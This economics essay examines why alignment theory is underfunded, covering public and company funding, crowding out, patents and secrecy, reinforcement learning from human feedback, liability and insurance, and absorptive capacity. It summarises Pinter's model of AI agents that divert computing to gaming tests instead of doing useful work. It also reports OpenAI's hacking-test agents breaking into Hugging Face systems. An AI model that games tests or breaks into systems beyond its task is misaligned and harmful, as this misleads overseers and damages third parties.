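OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the fund. Its finance chief has said that annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and later press reports put it at more than twice that. At $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $7.5 million in a little over three hours. OpenAI was losing money in 2025, but it could clearly have given more.

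OpenAI's reasons for funding outside research are close to Nelson's argument. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it says that its own researchers are best placed for work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". It wants outsiders to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. It also argues that today's dominant methods may stop working as AI advances, in which case research that doesn't build on them would matter most.

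OpenAI said much less about who should pay. A company could agree that universities are the best place for theory and still fund all of it, as companies do when they pay a university to run a clinical trial. OpenAI's small share of the funding suggests that it expects others to pay most of the cost, as public goods theory would predict.

The companies also pay for mathematics that is not about alignment. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic committed $5 million each to a Simons Foundation programme that will help mathematicians check and understand results produced by AI, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). Anthropic's share includes computing and model access as well as cash. The companies' spending on theory inside their own laboratories is much harder to establish, since none of the large ones publishes a figure.

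| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27m (about $36m) | Alignment of all kinds, including theory |
| OpenAI's part of that fund | $7.5m | The same |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $108m, plus $52m with conditions | Theory and related experiments |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety, security and training | $351m in 2025, over $1b expected in 2026 | Mostly other safety work |
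| National Science Foundation | $8.8b in 2026, $4.0b requested for 2027 | All fields of science |
| AI companies' own laboratories | Not published | Not published |

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changes course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was working on alignment theory long before most of this money arrived, and it has since largely given up on it. MIRI employed the inventors of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy gave it about $7.7 million in 2020. At the end of that year, MIRI reported that a newer research programme, begun in 2017 and kept mostly unpublished, had largely failed.

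In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and research third. Its leaders had come to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and that the best hope was an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The agent foundations team left later that year, and the remaining technical staff turned to questions such as how governments could enforce a halt.

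MIRI's leaders made this decision because they no longer thought their research would succeed soon enough, not because they lacked money. They still thought the problem mattered. In terms of the firm's test from the previous section, they had lowered their estimate of p, the chance of success.

### Is alignment theory underfunded?

A field is underfunded only if the next project in line for funding would be worth more than it costs. People often cite a small number of researchers or a large number of rejected applications as evidence of neglect, but neither is enough to show it. Very few people work on perpetual motion machines, for example, and that number is not too low.

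Suppose that a fund like the Alignment Project ranks 800 proposals from best to worst, each costing £450,000, and can pay for 60. Suppose also that the best is worth £3 million to society and each one after it is worth £40,000 less than the one before. The 60 winners are then worth about £109 million, four times their cost, but the 65th proposal is worth only £440,000, so only four of the rejected proposals were worth funding. If the value instead fell by £10,000 at each step, the fund would have turned down nearly 200 worthwhile projects. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how many worthwhile projects went unfunded. That depends on how quickly value falls below the top 60.

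AISI has not published the information that would settle this, such as its reviewers' scores. OpenAI wrote that its grant would let the fund support more of the projects it had already vetted. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about twelve projects. If those turn out well, that would be good evidence that the next one was also worth funding, although most theoretical projects will take years to judge.

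Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing good proposals and says staff time is its main constraint, so some of the projects it rejects are probably worth more than they cost. It also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, additional funding might achieve little unless it also brought in more researchers.

Resolution makes the fullest case that theory in particular is neglected. Its founders argue that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that no large organisation concentrated on alignment theory before theirs. Experiments can show that a model behaves well in situations researchers control. The founders want principled reasons to expect the same behaviour elsewhere. They hope to find them by combining theory and experiments, but admit that all of these attempts could fail.

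The opposing view is that funders have already paid for theory and received little. The main example is MIRI, which abandoned the work after years of support. Resolution's founders also concede that none of the non-profits working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train their largest models. They say this is because small groups cannot afford the engineers and computing needed to turn an idea into something a company could use. That is plausible but untested, and the founders were raising money for a large organisation.

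I think the disappointing record counts mainly against agent foundations, where MIRI did most of its work. It counts much less against interpretability theory, since the work on superposition has already proved useful on a commercial model. Claims of neglect also go out of date. Irving complained about resources a year before he had $108 million to spend, and a field that needed money in 2024 may now mainly need people.

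### Crowding out

Outside money can also fail by replacing money that a company would have spent anyway, which economists call crowding out. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million on interpretability theory and a government then gives universities $4 million for the same work. If the company cuts its budget to $6 million, total spending stays at $10 million and crowding out is complete. If it cuts to $8 million, total spending rises by only $2 million, half the amount of the public money. The company might also raise its budget to $11 million because the universities' results make its own research more productive, which is called crowding in.

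Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of evidence in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000). Of the 33 sets of results, 11 showed public money replacing private money. Replacement was more common in studies of individual firms and laboratories (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries and countries (2 of 14).

David, Hall and Toole did not conclude that crowding out is rare. Governments tend to give contracts to firms that are already good at research, so a firm with public money may spend more of its own money on research for reasons unrelated to the contract. Public spending can also raise scientists' pay, so a country's companies may spend more on research without doing more of it, which looks like crowding in.

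Training a scientist takes years, so a sudden increase in government research spending mostly raises the salaries of existing scientists. Austan Goolsbee studied this problem in 1998 and estimated that studies which ignore it may overstate the effect of American government research spending by as much as 30 to 50 percent. Alignment theory is especially exposed because it has so few experienced researchers. Resolution pays much more than universities and non-profits normally do, and its founders admit that they may worsen the shortage of senior researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

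*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem of governments choosing promising subjects to fund by using a quirk in the rules of the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Panels of scientists organised by subject rank the applications, but institutes organised by disease pay for them. Whether an application near the cutoff wins therefore depends partly on the other applications in its panel, and some subjects receive extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise.

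An extra $10 million in grants for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private firms. The count included patents on related science whether or not they cited the funded work, so it accounts for patents that firms would have produced without the grants. More than half of the patents were for a different disease from the one the grant targeted, as Nelson would have expected. But drug companies depend on patents far more than AI companies do, and patent counts don't measure how much firms spent.

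*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) examines companies' own research, using data on American listed firms from 1980 to 2015. To find changes in public science that companies had not caused, it uses the party make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set agency budgets. That make-up affects how much each agency can spend, and each firm relies on some agencies' science more than others'.

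They then separated the effects of three things public science produces. Published knowledge had little or no effect on what established firms did. Newly trained PhD scientists led firms to do more research. Inventions from universities led firms to invent less and do less research, perhaps because start-ups used those inventions to compete with them. Established firms account for more than three-quarters of American business research, so these findings seriously challenge the idea that companies simply build on whatever universities publish.

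These findings suggest that whether outside money displaces company money depends on the kind of alignment theory. A theorem about idealised agents resembles published knowledge, and a company that would never have paid for it has no spending on it to cut. A finished tool for finding faults in a language model resembles a university invention, and AI companies already build such tools themselves, so public money for the tool is much more likely to replace theirs. This extrapolates from ordinary listed companies to a handful of unusual ones, some of which do far more basic research than most firms.

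The wealth of these companies makes displacement more likely for anything they need soon. At $20 billion a year in revenue, OpenAI would take in the cost of the entire Alignment Project in about sixteen hours, so lack of cash would not stop it from funding a project it considered essential. If companies would have paid for half of the sixty projects, taxpayers and donors are spending £900,000, instead of £450,000, for each project that would not otherwise have been funded.

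When outside money displaces company money, the waste to society is smaller than it sounds, because the companies can spend what they save on something else. Public funding may also improve the research. The economist Arnaud Dyevre found that publicly funded research has much larger spillovers than private research. But displacement still transfers money to shareholders, which is hard to defend when they are rich, and that is a good reason to ask the companies to contribute more than a fifth.

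Some funders try to screen out displacement in advance. AISI, for example, asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding" (*Grants*). Applicants have a strong incentive to promise this, and AISI cannot easily check without knowing what companies plan to do. It could reduce the risk of displacement by choosing projects far from any product, but it has the least evidence that those projects are worth funding.

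## Whether AI companies can capture the returns from alignment theory

Under the firm's test, a company should pay for research only if it can keep a large enough share, s, of the value. That share depends on how easily rivals can copy the result and whether the company can charge the people who benefit.

### How firms keep the gains from research

David Teece asked in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why imitators often earn more than the firm that had the idea. One of his examples was EMI, a British music and electronics company that developed the CT scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. Competitors such as General Electric already had engineers who could service a complicated machine and salespeople who knew the hospitals.

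Teece used the term complementary assets for whatever a firm needs to profit from an idea besides the idea itself. Some are generic, like a factory that anyone can hire. Others are specialised, and an innovator who lacks them must build them or bargain with the firms that own them. Teece argued that when an idea is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to the owners of the specialised assets.

Richard Nelson later helped run two large surveys that asked companies how they protect their research. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Richard Levin, Nelson and colleagues had 650 research executives rate each method's effectiveness from 1 to 7. For new products, sales and service averaged 5.6, lead time (being first to market) 5.4, patents 4.3 and secrecy 3.6. Patents rated much higher in a few industries, notably drugs, where a rival can otherwise copy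 a molecule exactly.

Wesley Cohen, Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 manufacturing laboratories in 1994 for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). They asked each laboratory what percentage of its innovations a given method had effectively protected.

| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Complementary manufacturing | 46% | 43% |
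| Complementary sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Laboratories that chose not to patent an invention often said that rivals could invent around the patent or that the application would reveal too much. Both surveys record managers' opinions about manufactured goods and don't cover theorems, but they suggest that companies rely less on legal ownership of an idea than on moving quickly, keeping it secret and having a business that can use it.

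### Patents, secrecy and lead time

Patents are a poor fit for alignment theory. American courts do not allow patents on mathematical formulas, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. European law also excludes mathematical methods as such. A technical procedure built on mathematics can sometimes be patented, as RSA was. A company might therefore be able to patent a new procedure for separating the overlapping features in a neural network, but it could not patent a theory of why they overlap.

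Even a valid patent may be worth little, because when a company trains its models in private, outsiders have few signs of the methods it used. Google holds a US patent on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, and its rivals have built their businesses on that design.

Secrecy is more promising, and AI companies have moved towards it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval to publish harder to get. These restrictions mainly protect recipes for building strong models. Companies still publish a good deal of interpretability research, including the work on superposition.

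A theorist who moves to a new employer can remember a theorem, whereas a secret recipe may involve hundreds of settings that nobody can memorise. California, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still forbids departing employees to take confidential files, but a company would struggle to prove that a former employee had reused an argument. Sometimes a rival only needs to learn that a result is true, because its own theorists can then look for a proof.

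Lead time helps a company that can use a result immediately. If an interpretability method finds faults that would have delayed a product, six months of exclusive use could be valuable. A six-month lead is worth almost nothing for a result in agent foundations that may have no use for ten years.

### Frontier models and computing power

The best complementary assets in AI are the frontier models themselves, the computing power to train and run them, and the customers who already use them. A developer that has these can apply a published result to its own products as soon as it appears, which few other organisations can do.

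This control also limits what outsiders can study. Anthropic's researchers could find and amplify the Golden Gate Bridge feature because they could read and change the numbers inside Claude 3 Sonnet. An ordinary customer can only send text to the model and read its replies. Outside interpretability researchers therefore work mostly on open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the trained network.

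Researchers who have access to a network still need computing power to study it. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made networks that separate the features of its small open models. Few universities could have produced the collection themselves, because it took about 15 percent as much computing as training one of those models, the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and required storing about 20 million gigabytes of the model's internal activity.

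Teece's argument implies that an outside theorist will earn little even from a very useful idea about features. She needs a developer to apply it, and the developer can read her paper for free. If she keeps the idea secret, she faces Arrow's problem of selling information that the buyer has not seen.

The same assets give the developer a good reason to use theory but a weaker reason to pay for it. If a result would save a developer $50 million in training costs, the developer saves that money whether its own staff or a university proved the result. Paying for the research adds only the value of getting the result earlier, or of getting one that nobody else would have produced.

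### What companies can sell

Formal verification and interpretability both support businesses. The German company AbsInt sells commercial licences for CompCert, a verified compiler. Amazon sells a tool with its cloud services that turns a company's written policy into logical rules and checks a language model's answers against them. The tool suits rules that people can state exactly, such as who qualifies for a refund.

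Goodfire, a San Francisco interpretability company, sells tools and services for examining and adjusting models' internal features. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and in February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Investors evidently expect customers to pay for this work, but Goodfire still has to earn the revenue its valuation assumes.

AI companies sell software, computing and expert help, but the theory behind these products remains free to everyone, including competitors. The companies have a reason to fund theory that improves their own tools within a few years. Such work is closer to applied research than basic research.

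Agent foundations has no comparable product. A logical inductor is too slow to run in practice, and a definition of correctability is useful mainly to researchers trying to improve it. A theorist could work as a consultant, but clients would be paying for her judgement, and anyone could still use her theorems for free.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

One alignment idea, learning from human preferences, did become very valuable commercially. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula.

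The method has three steps. People look at two attempts at a task and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each attempt a score that predicts these choices. The AI system then practises to earn high scores. If the reward model gives two attempts scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If two options have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will choose either one. A lead of 1.1 points raises the chance to about 75 percent for the higher-scoring option. When a person makes a choice that the model rated unlikely, training adjusts the scores to make that choice more likely. Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

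The paper was free to read, and for several years the method earned little money for anyone. Then, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied a version of it to GPT-3. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

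OpenAI's rivals already knew about reinforcement learning from human feedback when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic had described its own version that April, and DeepMind had used the method in September in a chatbot called Sparrow. Anthropic and Google both released competing chatbots in March 2023. Meta followed in July with Llama 2, a family of open-weight models, after collecting more than a million human comparisons of model responses.

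The method could also spread through researchers who changed employers. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of Christiano's co-authors, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Another, Jan Leike, went from DeepMind to OpenAI and in 2024 to Anthropic. Secrecy would have slowed the method's spread, but probably not by many years.

OpenAI nevertheless did very well. It had a four-month lead, a famous product and a model worth improving. That model was the complementary asset, and it cost far more than the alignment step. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training their largest model to follow instructions took less than 2 percent as much computation as training GPT-3. A university could have afforded the alignment step long before it could have afforded to train GPT-3.

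Nobody can say how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from human feedback, since ChatGPT also depended on a strong underlying model. The case still supports Teece's argument, because the companies that profited were the ones with large models, whether or not they had helped invent the method. It is also a favourable case for private funding, because training on human feedback made chatbots more pleasant to use in ways customers noticed. A result that only reduced the chance of a rare disaster would not have sold any subscriptions.

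### Harm to people who are not customers

Much of the value of alignment theory would come from preventing harm, and much of that harm would otherwise fall on people who have bought nothing from the AI company. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test.

Suppose a theorem would let an AI company prevent a type of accident that costs its customers $20 million a year and everyone else $180 million. Customers would pay up to $20 million a year extra for the safer model. Even if the company had a perfect patent, no rival copied the theorem and no employee left, it would collect at most 10 percent of the theorem's value, because the other beneficiaries would not be paying it. In theory they could jointly offer it money, but there may be millions of them, which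 would make that hard to organize.

A seed company with perfect ownership of hybrid corn could in principle have charged farmers for the higher yield, and the farmers could have recovered the cost from people who bought corn. Better property rights would therefore have closed most of the gap between private and social returns. Ordinary science also produces some benefits that reach people who never buy the product, as vaccines do, but in alignment theory these benefits may be most of the value.

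Three recent papers examine how far markets, law and insurance can close this gap.

### When business customers bear the cost

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency, not the provider, faces the fines or reputational damage.

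The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds safety training of its own, and competes for travellers. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider invests even though it bears no accident costs, because a safer model saves the agencies money and the provider can charge them for part of the saving.

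An AI provider gets only part of what its safety training saves its customers, so it may stop too early. Suppose 100 travel agencies use its model for their chatbots, and every piece of training data costs $1. The provider's data is less relevant to travel, so suppose 2,500 pieces of it replace 50 that each agency would collect itself (a square-root relationship). Collecting 2,500 pieces costs the provider $2,500 and saves the agencies $50 each, or $5,000, and this is the best amount for the industry as a whole. But if bargaining gives the provider half of each saving, its profit is highest at 625 pieces, which save each agency $25. If each agency wants at least as much safety as 50 of its own pieces would provide, it collects the missing 25 itself. The chatbots end up equally safe, but the industry spends $625 more than it needed to.

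Competition pushes the agencies in the opposite direction. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so each spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Tsoy also considered making the provider liable. If the law moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider recovers the money through higher fees and safety does not change. Additional liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest.

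The model leaves out catastrophes, and its main measure of welfare ignores direct harm to consumers. It also assumes that no agency gains enough of an advantage from the language model to drive others out of business. Safety in the model comes from collecting more data for known methods such as human feedback, not from theory. The results therefore explain why companies keep improving the safety their customers care about, and why even that investment can fall short.

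### When every firm shares the loss

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies harm that spreads across the economy. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements but wrote in a personal capacity. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and a score on some unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work the test was meant to measure. The firm's owner knows this but cannot stop it directly.

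Market prices limit test gaming somewhat. If agents at every software company use more of their capacity to game tests, they do less useful work and the companies need fewer human engineers. Engineers' wages then fall, which makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents care partly about profit, this gives them a reason to return to useful work.

A second force weakens this restraint. As the agents divert more capacity in total, a disaster that would destroy part of every firm's income becomes more likely. The disaster wouldn't reduce the agents' test scores, so as the risk grows, the agents expect to gain less from useful work and divert still more.

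When the second force is strong enough, the same economy can reach very different outcomes. In one illustration, Pinter found three, with the agents diverting about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity. The model's formula puts the chance of disaster at about 14 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the last. Which outcome occurs depends partly on what the agents expect one another to do.

Each owner is too small to affect the chance of disaster noticeably, so it ignores the risk that its own agents add. In an economy with one industry, this can lead firms to install too much AI capacity. It also reduces what any one firm would pay for a better way to control its agents, because most of the reduction in risk goes to others. Pinter found that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checks on agents can make people better off. Adding checks without cutting capacity doesn't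 always help, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable.

The conclusion about excess capacity may not hold when two industries make products that go together, such as software and consumer devices. More AI in one industry can raise the price of the other's product and draw the other's agents back to useful work. Society might then want more investment in the first industry.

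The numbers are even weaker, because no data exist on how much capacity agents divert. Pinter asked several AI models for plausible values. Their twelve central estimates imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity and that the chance of disaster is at most 1.3 percent. In two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied, the chances were about 68 and 83 percent. Because these figures rest on AI models' guesses about AI systems, the mechanism deserves more attention than the estimates.

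### Liability and insurance

Courts could in principle give companies a reason to prevent harm to everyone, not only their customers. If the company in the theorem example had to compensate non-customers for their $180 million a year in losses, preventing the accidents would be worth the full $200 million to it. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and lawyers call a firm that owes more than it can pay judgment-proof. A firm worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage bears at most a tenth of the loss.

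Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI companies could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. The largest listed companies could, but many start-ups might not. Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the main problem, doubting that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That seems right for a loss of that size, but it does not apply to the disasters that leaders of these companies have warned of, which would exceed any firm's assets.

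Trout put more weight on competition. A company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts will win customers, so companies work hard on that problem. Reducing the chance of a rare disaster wins few customers, and a start-up that is losing money may worry more about falling behind than about an accident that will probably never happen. As evidence, Trout cited reports that companies had rushed tests for dangerous abilities, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research prioritized more. The survey measured researchers' opinions, and many of them might want more money for research of any kind.

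The paper also applies Nelson's argument about spillovers to AI safety research, which often has large upfront costs. Trout exempted improvements to established methods, citing human feedback, which companies have refined extensively. Trout expected a shortage of exploratory work, such as designing systems that are safe from the outset or come with formal guarantees. The history of human feedback fits this division, since companies spent heavily on it only after it became useful in products.

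Trout proposes requiring the leading AI companies to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a single insurer that they own together. Because this insurer would pay for an accident at any of them, a result that made all of them safer would reduce its costs at every company. It would therefore have a reason to fund research that no single company would. Car insurers have similarly funded a joint institute that tests vehicles and develops safety technology.

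American nuclear power is a closer precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plant owners realised that one company's carelessness could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and an insurer owned by the industry now requires its customers to be members. But the owners already had liability insurance from another insurer before the accident, so insurance alone did not prevent it. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, although the company did not fund the paper.

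The insurer would still have no reason to prevent harm beyond its policy limits, and it would want results that affect the products it insures. Trout expected more money for methods of controlling untrustworthy AI agents, tests of dangerous abilities and possibly interpretability, but not for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to existing products. That work would still need public grants, and agent foundations, which is further from any product, would need them at least as much.

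## Why AI companies still employ theorists: the capacity to use outside research

AI companies capture little of the value of theory, yet several employ theorists. Firms in older industries also pay for some basic research themselves. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, explained this by arguing that research produces both new findings and a staff who can understand and use what other people find, an ability they called absorptive capacity.

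### Learning from other people's research

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal argued that companies, like individuals, learn best in fields where they already know something. They drew on studies of how individuals learn. Students who already knew Pascal, for instance, learned another programming language much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they understood the concepts behind it. By contrast, economists who followed Nelson and Arrow usually treated a leaked result as free for anyone to learn and use.

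Their model fits in one line, which Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates:

z = M + γ × (θ × R + T)

Here z is the useful knowledge a company gains in a year, M is its own research, R is all its rivals' research, and θ is the fraction of R that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university papers. The company can use only a fraction γ of the leaked research and T. This fraction, called its absorptive capacity, rises with M, though each extra dollar of research adds less. If γ is zero, the company learns only from its own research.

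A company's capacity to use outside research, γ, depends most on its own research when outside knowledge is hard to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal expected absorption to be harder in fields that move fast or build heavily on earlier findings, and when outsiders do not have the company's needs in mind, as is usually true of university theorists.

Suppose a company's rivals spend $500 million a year on research, and leave out universities, so that T is zero. Each million dollars the company spends on its own research lets it use another 1 percent of the knowledge that leaks from its rivals. This straight-line relationship simplifies the curve in the model. Suppose useful knowledge worth z million dollars earns the company 6√z million dollars, so it needs four times the knowledge to earn twice as much.

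If 20 percent of the rivals' research leaks, $100 million worth of it is available to learn from. A company that spends $18 million on research can use 18 percent of that, or $18 million, which brings its useful knowledge to $36 million. It earns 6 × √36, or $36 million, for a profit of $18 million. The table gives the profit for other budgets and for a larger leak.

| Own research | Fraction of leaks it can use | Profit if 20% leaks | Profit if 60% leaks |
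|---|---|---|---|
| $9m | 9% | $16.5m | $27.0m |
| $18m | 18% | **$18.0m** | $32.9m |
| $36m | 36% | $14.9m | **$36.0m** |
| $54m | 54% | $8.4m | $34.2m |

The best budget doubles, from $18 million to $36 million, because the company has more to learn and must do research to learn it. A company that could use every leak without doing any research would instead cut its budget, from $9 million if nothing leaked to zero if $100 million worth of research leaked, since its first million would then bring in only about $300,000.

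The table leaves out what rivals learn from the company. If their learning costs the company 10 cents for each dollar of its research when 20 percent leaks, and 30 cents when 60 percent leaks, its best budget still rises, from about $15 million to about $21 million. But if the loss at 60 percent were more than about 56 cents, the larger leak would reduce the best budget. Cohen and Levinthal likewise concluded that leaks encourage research most when rivals' advances do a company little harm.

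### Why the research is sometimes basic

Nelson expected basic research mainly from firms with many products, such as Du Pont. Cohen and Levinthal explained why firms with few products might do it too. A company whose technology depends on advances in basic science needs staff who know that science, so it can use a discovery quickly or respond when a competitor makes one. Their argument applies to AI companies, which have narrower businesses than Du Pont.

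The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg reached a similar view in 1990. According to AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of his article, he argued that the best way for a firm to stay connected to a research community may be to take part in it by doing basic research. People who contribute results hear about new work early and know whom to ask about it.

Rosenberg also thought that some basic research happens by accident. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories, for example, were trying to remove noise from a radio antenna when they found radiation left over from the Big Bang. He added that researchers may have different aims from their employers and that basic research can show government buyers that a firm is competent.

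### The evidence

Cohen and Levinthal tested their model on research spending from 1975 to 1977 by 1,719 business units of 318 American firms. They combined this data with the survey by Levin, Nelson and colleagues, in which research managers had also rated, from 1 to 7, how much each of eleven sciences mattered to progress in their industry. If outside science simply replaced a company's own research, companies would spend less on research in industries where more outside science was useful.

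For basic sciences such as physics and biology, they found the opposite. A rating one point higher was associated with research spending that was higher by 0.189 percent of sales, or about $1.9 million for a business with $1 billion in sales. For applied sciences, which companies can absorb more easily, a rating one point higher was associated with spending that was lower by 0.080 percent of sales. Computer science, which they had classed as applied, behaved like a basic science, perhaps because it was moving so fast.

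They also looked at leaks between competitors in four groups of industries. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies spent more on research where leaks were greater, although the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance under one method.

This evidence is indirect, because Cohen and Levinthal could not observe how well any company learned. Industries close to basic science may also spend more on research because they have more valuable things to discover. Later studies support the idea in other ways. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) lists several, including one of industries in thirteen OECD countries and one of drug companies. Leahy and Neary found Katharine Wakelin's study the most persuasive. She compared exporters that innovated with exporters that did not, and found that the innovators' exports responded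 more to other firms' research.

It is less clear whether leaks raise research spending overall. Ceccagnoli (2005), in *Firm Heterogeneity, Imitation, and the Incentives for Cost Reducing R&D Effort*, wrote that economists had not agreed on whether leaks lower it. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, showed that needing to do research in order to learn from each other can lead two competing firms to do less of it. A firm that learns easily from its rival gives the rival a reason to do less research, which leaves the firm less to learn. In his model, this happens when the market is large and research greatly improves a firm's ability to learn.

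Under one formula, a firm that does x units of research can use x ÷ (1 + x) of its rival's results. Going from one unit to two raises that share from 50 to 67 percent, but going from nine to ten raises it only from 90 to 91 percent. A firm in a large market does so much research that doing more barely raises the share it can use, while its rival can use nearly everything the firm finds. AI companies are probably in this position in model training. In alignment theory they have so few people that one more could still greatly increase how much outside research they can use.

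### Theorists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

No AI company publishes a list of its theorists, so the record comes mainly from papers and departures. It is fullest for three developers.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety via Debate*, which proposed a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly, a problem known as scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because each debater can point to the step where the other went wrong. In an early test, a program given six random pixels of a handwritten digit recognised 59 percent of digits. When two debaters chose the pixels, it recognised 89 percent.

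The three also showed that two perfect debaters could, in theory, let a judge with limited time settle a class of questions that includes who would win certain long games with perfect play. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of questions the judge could settle by checking short proofs.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on theory. Irving moved to DeepMind, where in 2023 he, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras removed the original result's unrealistic assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In their version, an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against a dishonest opponent that uses far more. Irving, who had led debate theory at both OpenAI and DeepMind, then left for the UK AI Security Institute.

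OpenAI made the largest public commitment. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's best-known paper was experimental. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model and found that GPT-4 often did better than that model. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power.

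OpenAI still employed theorists after that. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist known for his work on complexity theory, joined in 2024 and helped develop a method that trains models to reason about written safety rules before answering.

Anthropic has the longest continuous record in interpretability theory. Chris Olah, who had led similar work at OpenAI, published a mathematical account of small language models with colleagues in 2021, the year before the paper on superposition. Google DeepMind's interpretability group adopted the method that grew out of the work on superposition and released Gemma Scope. In March 2025 the group reported that a much simpler technique was better at detecting harmful requests, and it gave the method a lower priority. Later that year it announced a more practical approach, judging its research by whether it helped with specific safety problems.

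Google DeepMind has also published work close to agent foundations. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes in its surroundings must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. In 2018 a DeepMind group working on verification, which included Pushmeet Kohli, trained image classifiers that came with a proof that small changes to an image would not alter the answer. Nobody has extended such guarantees to a frontier language model. Kohli later led the company's work on using AI in science.

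### Absorptive capacity or concern about safety

If companies employ theorists to learn from outsiders, their teams should be small, follow outside work closely and concentrate on what the company can use. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, using a game that researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere had proposed three years earlier. Anthropic's method for separating features came from dictionary learning, which neuroscientists had used in the 1990s to model vision. In both cases the staff could recognise a useful idea from outside because they were already working on the problem. Google DeepMind's change of direction also fits, since the group moved towards results it could use.

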